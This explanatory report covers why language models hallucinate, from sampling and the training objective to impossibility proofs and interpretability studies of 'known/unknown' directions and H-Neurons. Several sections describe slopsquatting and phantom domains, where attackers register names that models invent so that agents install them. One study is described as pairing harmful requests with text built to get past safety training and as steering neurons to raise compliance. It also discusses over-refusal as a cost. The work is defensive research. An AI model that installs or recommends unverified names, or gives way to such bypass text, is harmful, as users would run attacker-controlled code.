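# Intrinsic hallucination in language models and the trade-off between refusal and helpfulness

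## How a language model comes to name something that does not exist

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question or complete a program from its opening lines. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models, and programmers use the same models to write code and choose the ready-made software packages that the code needs. Models sometimes produce a plausible statement that is false, or a plausible name for something that does not exist. Researchers call this hallucination.

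In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. The dissertation, from 2001, is actually titled *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. The other two models gave different titles and years, and one wrongly placed the degree at Harvard. ChatGPT's answer has the right field and university, and nothing in its form shows that the title is wrong.

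A wrong dissertation title misleads a reader, but a wrong package name or web address can do more harm because a computer will try to fetch whatever it points to. A hallucinated name is the name of a package, web domain, code repository or skill (an add-on for an AI assistant) that did not exist when a model produced the name. Someone can often register the name afterwards and then control what people find there.

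### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, of which most are whole words and roughly a third are pieces of words (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). A model can combine these pieces to write words that are missing from its vocabulary and names that nobody has ever used.

For the text so far, the model computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

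$$P_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software then samples, or randomly draws, one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The operator sets the temperature, *T*. At *T* = 1, the software uses the model's learned probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. Most systems also discard the least likely tokens before the draw.

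Tokens are drawn at random even in factual answers because always taking the top token makes text dull and repetitive, as Barolo notes. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026) argue in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* that, if the model's probabilities are good estimates, the top token carries the lowest risk of error at each step, yet generators restricted to it are less useful. Their video generator, which runs on the same loop with image patches in place of words, froze after four frames when restricted to the top choice.

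They also asked a small Llama 3 model which river flows through Braunschweig. The correct answer is the Oker. With loose sampling settings, the model answered "Ocker", which is not a river. When they excluded every token below 6% probability, it named the Oste. With a 15% floor, it named the Oder and added that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. This was one question to one small, compressed model, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur, but the stricter settings only replaced a nonexistent river with real ones that flow elsewhere. Sampling chooses among continuations that are already likely under the model, so it cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

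The probabilities themselves come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text, trillions of tokens for current models, and adjust its internal parameters θ so that the token which really comes next becomes more probable. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_k)\right]$$

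Here *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the tokens so far and *x*ₖ₊₁ is the one that follows in the training text. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text and has no term for truth. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes the ideal probability of a token as the share of times it followed that exact string of tokens in the training data. If a string occurs ten times and the same token follows it nine times, the target is 0.9. If a string never occurs, there is nothing to count, and the model extrapolates from similar strings, which lets it answer questions nobody has asked before.

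Post-training then shapes this base model into an assistant through example conversations and rewards for good answers. This can reduce hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that have done so, but they argue that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" encourage it. The assistant still generates its answers one token at a time, from a probability distribution that post-training has reshaped.

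### Two install commands

A toy example shows how the loop produces a package name. Programmers install a package by typing a command such as `getpkg install`, followed by the package's name. One user asks for a package that draws charts, and thousands of tutorials recommend `zorb+chart`. Another wants to read the log files of a Quibbex weather station, for which nobody has written a package. All names and numbers are made up, and the package names contain a plus sign so that nobody can register them on the real registries PyPI and npm, which don't accept that character in a name.

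In both cases the model has already written `getpkg install`, and the temperature is 1.

| Step | Charts: a well-known package exists | Quibbex logs: no package exists |
|---|---|---|
| First token drawn | `zorb` (0.90) | `quibbex` (0.62) |
| Second token drawn | `+chart` (0.97) | `+parser` (0.40) |
| Third token drawn | end of line (0.98) | end of line (0.90) |
| Probability of the whole name | 0.86 | 0.22 |

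The training text contained the exact command for the charts many times, so one token gets most of the probability at each step. It didn't contain the answer for the Quibbex, but it did contain many device packages named with the device's name followed by "parser" or "reader". So after `quibbex` the model gives `+parser` a probability of 0.40, `+reader` 0.30, `+log` 0.20 and `+tools` 0.10, and happens to sample `+parser`.

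In both columns, the model scores every token, converts the scores to probabilities, draws a token and appends it to the text. It does not check a list of packages in either run. The chart command is correct because it appeared often in the training text. The training text also contained many commands similar to the Quibbex one, which is why the model produces that command in a valid format.

Lowering the temperature does not help the second user. At *T* = 0.5, the probability of `+parser` rises from 0.40 to 0.53, and near *T* = 0 it approaches 1. The model then writes the same nonexistent name every time, which makes it easier for someone to predict the name and register it.

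The totals in the last row differ, and a low total can help warn that a name is invented if the model is well calibrated, meaning that the probability it gives its answers matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Even with good calibration, the warning is imperfect. The probability may be split among three real packages that serve the same purpose, leaving each with a low total, while an invented name may follow such a regular naming habit that it scores 0.9.

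Kalai and colleagues trace a language model's errors to fitting it to the distribution of language, not to writing one token at a time. In purely statistical terms, they write, generating text token by token matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. Their lower bound on errors also covers generators that work in other ways.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, and developers can add a tool that queries a list of existing packages before the model commits to a name. This check is outside the generation loop, so it happens only if somebody builds it and the agent uses it. An agent can also run the install command itself, without a person reading the name first.

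### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Intrinsic hallucination here means hallucination that arises from the ordinary way a model is trained and generates text. The Quibbex case is an example, because no bug, attack or corrupt data played a part. Such hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers a fixed set of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

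Much of the research literature uses the word "intrinsic" differently. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that condense a news article into one sentence, and sorted the errors by where the material came from. One summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article had presented him as a likely candidate. This error is intrinsic because the summary misrepresents information in the article. Another summary made an extrinsic error by giving the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which appears nowhere in the article. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, applied the same division to translation, dialogue and other tasks. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts extrinsic output.

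Extrinsic material can be true and even welcome. One summariser correctly added that the London election was in 2016, a date missing from the article, but in the same sentence it named a Member of Parliament, "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations from the systems of 2020 were wrong.

A chatbot often has no source document to contradict, so *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. Its example is a model that describes the unique collections of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. The name `quibbex+parser` is also extrinsic in that taxonomy, which classifies output by what it conflicts with. In this report the name counts as intrinsic, because the term refers here to how the output came about.

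Another difference concerns outdated knowledge. Bang and colleagues do not count an answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the training data, even when the world has since changed. That exemption is too broad for security. If a package's owner deleted it after the model's training data ended, installing it by name today may expose a user to the same danger as installing an invented one, so its name also counts as hallucinated.

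### Three ways of declining

A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer because it does not know. It could tell the second user that it knows of no package for Quibbex logs, without offering a name. In a safety refusal, a model declines because the request is harmful. It may refuse to write a program that steals the passwords saved in a colleague's browser, for example, whether or not it is able to write one.

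Over-refusal means declining a request that the model could have answered correctly and safely. In a typical case, a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process and the model refuses, apparently because of the word "kill". Over-refusal also includes excessive caution about facts, such as claiming to know of no package for drawing charts. The literature does not keep these terms separate. Bang and colleagues, for example, use "refusal" for a model declining to describe something nonexistent, which is abstention as defined above.

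### Why anyone can claim an unused name

A registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, is a public store from which users install software packages by name. The installer downloads whatever the registry holds under the requested name, and the package's code may run during installation. Anyone with an account can generally publish under an unclaimed name without proving any right to it, although the registries block some names, such as close imitations of popular packages. The registries are deliberately open so that even a student can publish a useful tool in an afternoon.

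Web domains work in much the same way. A domain is the part of a web address that identifies the site, such as example.com. Companies called registrars sell the right to use an unclaimed domain, usually by the year, and the buyer controls what visitors see. A few endings, such as .gov, require proof of eligibility, but .com does not.

If nobody has registered a hallucinated name, trying to use it usually produces an error, which reveals that the model made the name up. Once someone registers the name, that warning disappears. Slopsquatting is registering a package under a hallucinated name so that people or agents who trust the model install it. A phantom domain is a hallucinated web domain that an attacker has registered or could register. In both cases, the attacker needs only a good guess at what the model will write, not access to the model's internals or the victim's computer.

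### Lower failure rates and security boundaries

Suppose a better prompt or further training cuts invented names to one in a thousand requests. A programmer who asks for ten packages a week would then see about one invented name every two years. An attacker needs only one that the model later repeats to other people. By sending the model 5,000 such requests, the attacker would expect to get five invented names and have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one. The attacker can also concentrate on obscure subjects, where the rate may be well above average.

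A security boundary is a control meant to hold against an adversary who chooses the inputs. A measure that only makes failure less common can be well worth having, but it is not a security boundary. For example, an installer that accepts only packages on an approved list rejects `quibbex+parser` however often the model writes it. The protection then depends on the quality of the list and on there being no way around the installer, not on the model's error rate.

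Developers often combine imperfect safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring to limit the damage when one of them fails, an approach the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes as defence in depth. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report's 2026 edition, which also calls current risk management techniques fallible. If each safeguard only lowers the failure rate, some failures will remain, and a persistent attacker can keep asking.

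The cases that follow bear on four questions:

1. Is the invention of names inherent in how developers train models and how models generate text?
2. Does the same mechanism make the models helpful?
3. What do users lose when a model declines to answer?
4. Can prompting, or supplying the model with retrieved documents, protect against an adversary who needs only a rare output?

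## The mathematical case that some hallucination is unavoidable

Several research groups have published proofs that language models must hallucinate. The proofs start from different assumptions, and people often draw stronger conclusions from them than they support. The 2025 proof by Kalai and colleagues is the most useful here because it relates a model's error rate to how hard it is to tell a valid answer from an invalid one.

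### Producing an answer and checking one

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. No rule connects a person's name with their birthday, so a model that never saw the date in training cannot work it out.

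*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that producing valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them. It defines a task called Is-It-Valid, in which each test item must be labelled valid or invalid. All the plausible strings of some kind, such as statements about people's birthdays, are divided into a set *V* of valid strings, which includes "I don't know", and a set *E* of errors. Half of the test items come from the training text, which is assumed, in the model's favour, to be free of errors. The other half come from *E*, with every error equally likely.

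A language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every string. The rule is to label a string valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. Corollary 1 of the paper then states:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

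- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text. The model here is a base model, fresh from pretraining.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the rule labels wrongly.
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid strings and of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the strings above the threshold and add up the probability that the model gives them, then add up the probability that they have in the training text. δ is the gap between the two totals.

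The rule can go wrong in two ways, and one is to accept an error. The errors share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of it. But the rule accepts a string only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice that share. Accepted errors are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

The rule can also reject a valid string. Valid strings make up half of the test, so if rejected ones make up 5% of the test, they make up 10% of the training text. When δ is small, the model also spends about 10% of its output on strings below the threshold. Hardly any of that output can be valid, because there are at most |*V*| valid strings below the threshold, each with probability at most 1/|*E*|, for a total of at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest is error. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

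### The birthday case

For questions with prompts, Kalai and colleagues prove the same formula with a small change. The ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. Suppose that the rule mislabels 10% of the items and that δ is 0.01. Then:

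$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2(0.10) - \frac{2}{364} - 0.01 \;\approx\; 0.18$$

So at least 18% of the model's answers are wrong, although it labels 90% of the test items correctly.

A misclassification rate of 10% can arise naturally. For example, a model might have learned the birthdays of 80 people out of 100 and have no information about the other 20. For each of those 20, it spreads its guesses evenly, so every date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule then rejects every date, including the right one. Its accuracy on these people is 50%, the same as chance, and half of 20% gives the 10% misclassification rate. When someone asks the model for one of these birthdays, it guesses, and 364 guesses out of 365 are wrong, so its overall error rate is 19.9%. Since δ is zero in this example, the formula gives a minimum of about 19.5%, close to the actual rate.

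The result depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes it toward zero. If the model gives the strings above the threshold more total probability than they have in the text, scaling them all down slightly would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so the model is not at a minimum. They show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this kind of scaling, so δ is near zero at any minimum if the model is flexible enough to do the scaling. They also reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which shows that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, and matched less well afterwards. This evidence is indirect because the test required choosing among given answers rather than composing a statement.

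Besides lacking facts, a model may misclassify because it is too crude for the task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it errs at least half the time on this pair. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. A better model avoids errors like these, but no model can deduce an arbitrary birthday that was not in its training data.

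### Facts that appear only once

It is hard to count directly how many arbitrary facts a model has missed, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates this with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species new to her is then about 20%.

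The same reasoning works for facts, such as Kalai and Vempala's example of a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If 20% of the statements of this kind in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further true statements of this kind will be new to the model. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to statements absent from its training text, because ordinary text contains them that often. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so almost all of that probability goes to false statements.

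The model may remember every fact that it saw once. Those facts matter only because their number indicates how many others it never saw.

Under the assumptions of the proof, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

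Here *n* is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. The fraction before it is tiny when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, as they do for statements about who ate what and where. Kalai and Vempala guess that half of all posts about meals might appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half its statements about meals.

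They also constructed a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the seen-once share. It is a poor language model, but its existence means that nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general.

The main assumption is that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. This fails for someone who eats the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model can learn the habit and fill in the days missing from its training data. The result applies to arbitrary facts, so it does not imply that a model must get comparisons such as 572 < 120,523 wrong, where a rule determines the answer.

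Kalai and colleagues later recovered this result from the Is-It-Valid argument and extended it to prompts and to training text that sometimes includes "I don't know". The key step in their proof uses the fact that the training data contain nothing about an unseen person's birthday. The date can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, so no algorithm could have learned it. Their version of the bound subtracts a correction for chance, which is about 0.015 for 100 million training examples.

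### Questions built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a broader conclusion without using statistics. They treat a language model as a computer program that returns an output for every input, and the truth as a function that assigns each input exactly one correct output. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, it still gives a wrong output for at least one input.

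Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models down the side of a table and the questions along the top:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

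The bottom row reverses each bold answer on the diagonal. If the bottom row is the truth, model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The table can go on forever, with a row for every model at every stage of its training, as long as a program can list them all. There is then a set of correct answers for which every model in the table gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training.

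One mistake per model would hardly matter, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the construction to make each model wrong infinitely often. Answers can be any string, not just yes or no, so for each question they can choose a correct answer that differs from the answers of all the models listed so far. Model A then fails on every question, model B on every question from the second onward, and so on. They conclude that asking a model to reason step by step or check its own work cannot remove every error, because a model with such instructions is still a program of the same kind.

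The argument's weakness is that it defines the correct answers solely to contradict the models. The proof does not show that facts people ask about, such as birthdays or package names, behave like this. Xu and colleagues also name some ordinary problems that are too hard for a program with limited time. For example, listing every string of length *n* made from two letters takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model whose running time grows more slowly must fail once *n* is large enough. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain errors on questions that a model has the computing power to answer, and inventing a package name for a short program looks like such an error.

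Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever finish running, which nobody designed to make language models fail. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly in every case. If a model always answered yes or no and was wrong in only finitely many cases, adding a list of corrections would produce the algorithm that Turing ruled out. So a model that always answers must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

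Mohsin and colleagues conclude that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible", but their theorem allows the model to output only yes or no, with no option to decline. Their separate diagonalisation proof that every model fails on infinitely many questions does not work as printed. They pick the model to contradict on question *k* by computing *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so the construction contradicts each model in the list only once. The version by Xu and colleagues does not have this problem.

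### Breadth against validity

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2025) study another conflict, between avoiding invalid output and producing the full variety of valid output. Kalai and colleagues summarise these results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid strings or suffer mode collapse, failing to produce the full range of valid ones.

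Suppose a model's training text mentions the packages `zorb+chart`, `zorb+table` and `zorb+map`, and a user asks what else the family contains. A model that only repeats these three names makes no mistakes, but it will never mention `zorb+graph`, which exists but was left out of the training text. To produce that name, the model has to follow the naming pattern, and it could just as easily produce `zorb+plot`, which does not exist.

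This partly answers whether the same mechanism makes models helpful. Extending a pattern to new cases lets a model produce correct text it has never seen, but in this example it also produces the invented name. The proofs concern a model that must cover everything valid, whereas an assistant can leave some of it out, such as `zorb+graph`, and still be useful.

### What a model that says "I don't know" shows

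A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is useless, but it is a counterexample to any claim that all language models must hallucinate, so each proof has to exclude it.

In the formula of Kalai and colleagues, δ reflects how far the model's output departs from the training text. Suppose the model in the 100-birthday example instead gives the 80 dates it knows and says "I don't know" for the other 20. It makes no errors, but the training text in this example contained dates for all 100 people and never the reply "I don't know". The model puts 20% of its output on a reply that the text does not contain, so δ rises from 0 to 0.20. The lower bound then falls below zero and no longer rules out any error rate.

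Most people would prefer a model that admits when it doesn't know to one that guesses. The theorem allows such a model, but not one produced only by imitating the training text, since people rarely write about someone's birthday just to say they don't know it. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and note that post-training can reduce it while making the model less well calibrated. How much post-training reduces hallucination depends partly on whether developers' tests reward guessing.

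Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition counts every output except the one correct string as a hallucination. In their discussion, they limit the claim to "useful" models, which may decline any number of questions but must eventually answer one outside their training data. Even then, they conclude that the model will be wrong for some possible truth, which need not be the actual one. In terms of the conflict between breadth and validity, a model that always declines gives up all breadth.

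The proofs show that a model cannot both match the statistics of ordinary text, including its confident statements of arbitrary facts, and avoid errors on facts it never saw. They also show that no single program can be right about everything whatever the truth happens to be. Neither result rules out a system that answers a narrower range of questions and declines the rest.

### Whether the remaining errors can be made rare

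Even if every model fails on infinitely many inputs, people may almost never type those inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) base their reply to Xu and colleagues on this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. An infinite set can have a very small probability. For example, if you toss a coin until it lands heads, there are infinitely many possible toss counts above 20, but the chance of needing more than 20 tosses is about one in a million.

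Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem that every model fails infinitely often, and prove a slightly stronger version. They then prove that, with enough good training data, an algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are. The algorithm in their proof memorises every question in the training data with its answer, repeats the answer if the question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank.

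The training questions must come from the same distribution as the questions that users ask later, and every stored answer must be acceptable. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, the formula from Suzuki and colleagues gives a requirement of more than 10³⁰ examples, while developers train current models on roughly 10¹³ tokens. Suzuki and colleagues don't propose that anyone build this system, and they note that realistic assumptions about language would reduce the requirement. They aim to show that diagonalisation cannot explain the hallucinations that people actually encounter, which they attribute to the data or the algorithm.

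This is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues. It is consistent with the seen-once result, because with that much data nearly every likely question would have appeared many times and the seen-once share would be close to zero. Real training sets may be far from that point. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of the entities appears exactly once, even as the dataset grows.

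The theorem averages over questions drawn from the usual distribution, but an attacker looking for invented names can ask anything, so a low rate is not a security boundary. A lower rate among ordinary questions does still reduce the harm, because the attacker needs victims, and their questions are mostly ordinary.

### Whether the bound covers a package name

Unlike someone's birthday or lunch, a package name is usually mentioned more than once, and anyone can look it up.

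Kalai and Vempala discuss a similar case, references to books and articles. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on an institution's web page and in several indexes. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training text, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a model must invent them. Models have still invented references often enough to cause trouble in court. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be to blame, because a model must also fit many other kinds of information into its parameters. Packages resemble references. A popular package appears in thousands of programs and tutorials, and even an obscure one normally has a registry page and some code that uses it. The seen-once argument may apply to the most obscure packages, but it gives no reason to expect inventions across the whole range of packages.

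No package exists for the user who wanted to read log files from a Quibbex weather station. The seen-once theorem of Kalai and colleagues does not apply to this question, because it assumes that every question has a correct answer other than "I don't know". The general formula does apply, but it gives only a weak lower bound on the error rate. If there are 1,000 plausible invented names for the package, the threshold is 0.001, and the rule wrongly accepts the name `quibbex+parser` because its probability is 0.22. That mistake adds just 0.001 to the minimum error rate, since the name makes up only 1/2,000 of the test for that question, even though the model writes it in 22% of its answers.

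The formula gives a lower bound on the error rate. The bound is close to the true rate when a model spreads its guesses over many answers, as with unknown birthdays, but it can be far below the true rate when the model concentrates on a few wrong answers. Slopsquatting attackers want a name that the model will repeat, so the theorem may explain least about the invented names that matter most to them. Those names likely result from naming patterns the model has learned and limits on what it can store, neither of which is mathematically necessary.

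Search can also change the minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues state that their error analysis covers models with search and retrieval. This is correct in that the formula holds for any system that produces text with certain probabilities, however it arrives at them. But the minimum depends on how well the system separates valid strings from errors. If a program checks every package name against the registry's current list and discards names not on it, the combined system gives nonexistent names a probability of zero. It then never mistakes them for valid names, so the formula sets no minimum for this kind of error.

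Kalai and colleagues use a different argument to explain why search is not a cure-all. If a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing. Developers can change that incentive, so it does not make invented package names unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala explicitly support consulting a database of facts while generating text, even one compiled only from the training data. Xu and colleagues write that their theorem for individual models is "inapplicable" when a model receives outside knowledge, though they consider how well this works at scale an open question.

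The lookup shows only whether a package name exists, not whether the package does what the user asked for or whether its publisher is honest. Kalai and Vempala assume in their proof that facts stay fixed, but a registry changes every day. An invented name will pass the lookup once an attacker has registered it.

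## What experiments inside models show about answering and inventing

The proofs set a minimum on the error rate, but they treat a model only as a function that assigns probabilities to strings. They don't describe what happens inside it when it answers a question it should have declined. Researchers can study this directly in open models, where they can read and change every number the model computes.

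A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds something to it. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward networks (MLPs), whose basic units are neurons, add the results of calculations at a single token. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into the scores *z* that the softmax turns into probabilities.

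### A signal for familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They found circuits that separate familiar from unfamiliar entities and determine whether the model answers a factual question or says that it doesn't know. According to VentureBeat, the model declines to answer by default. A question about something familiar activates a group of internal features that inhibit this default, so the model answers.

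This can go wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. Familiarity with the name switches off the default refusal, so the model may invent details about a famous person while still declining to discuss an obscure one.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a related signal in two small open models from Google, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

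To find the signal they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates the residual stream *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here *d*ⱼ is a direction, *a*ⱼ is how active it is, and *b* is a constant. Ferrando and colleagues counted how often each direction was active on known and on unknown names. Some directions were active almost only on known names, or almost only on unknown ones, for all four entity types. In the 2B model, one direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

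The researchers then steered the chat version of the model by adding a multiple of one direction to the residual stream while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model abstain almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights made abstention much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced abstention only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

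So the signal with the stronger effect in Gemma marks unfamiliarity and turns abstention on, whereas in Claude a signal of familiarity turns it off. The vector added to steer Gemma was also large, about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The "unknown" direction affects whether the model can retrieve a fact as well as whether it declines to answer. Certain attention heads retrieve facts about an entity, and they attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction, these heads attended less even to known names. The researchers found this direction in the base model, which suggests that post-training used something that pretraining had already produced.

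### Neurons that predict a wrong answer

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that are more active when a model hallucinates. They asked six open models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times at temperature 1. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that carried the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not affect the comparison.

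For every neuron *j* and token *t*, they measured how much the neuron contributed to the output of its feed-forward network:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

The vector *h*ₜ is the network's whole output at that token, *h*ₜ⁽ʲ⁾ is the part that comes from neuron *j*, and the double bars denote a vector's length.

They averaged these contributions and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each neuron a weight, to identify the answer tokens in wrong answers. A penalty on the size of the weights forces most of them to zero. The neurons left with a positive weight are the H-Neurons, which make up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, depending on the model.

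Gao and colleagues compared these neurons with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the percentage of answers each classifier labelled correctly, for new trivia questions and for questions about things that do not exist, such as who makes a medicine with a made-up name.

| Model | Trivia: H-Neurons | Trivia: random | Nonexistent: H-Neurons | Nonexistent: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
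| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | **43.1** | **50.6** |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

The H-Neurons also did better than random neurons in all six models on biomedical questions and on another set of general questions. But in Llama 3.1 8B, they did worse than random neurons on questions about nonexistent things. Gao and colleagues overlook this result when they write that H-Neurons did better in every model and setting. The result matters here because a question about a nonexistent medicine is the closest of their tests to a request for a nonexistent package.

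The classifiers also worked on the base models, and in most of the models, post-training had changed the H-Neurons less than other neurons. These results fit the statistical argument that errors begin in pretraining, but they don't test the argument's formula.

### Turning the neurons up and down

To learn whether H-Neurons influence behaviour or merely accompany it, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3. A factor of 0 silences the neurons, 1 leaves them alone and 3 triples them. They ran the altered models on four tests:

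- **False premises.** The question assumes something untrue, for example that cats have feathers.
- **Misleading context.** The prompt supplies a false text, such as one about Marie Curie, and asks a question about it.
- **User pushback.** The user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer.
- **Harmful instructions.** The prompt combines one of 390 harmful requests with text designed to get past the model's safety training.

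Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept the premise, follow the false text, give up the correct answer or help with the harmful request. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, as the charts suggest, going from 0 to 3 adds only seven to nine points. The rise was also uneven. Gemma 3 4B, for example, gave in to pushback more often at first, then less often as the factor increased further.

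Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is false or unsafe. On this view, inventing an answer and helping with a harmful request are both forms of over-compliance.

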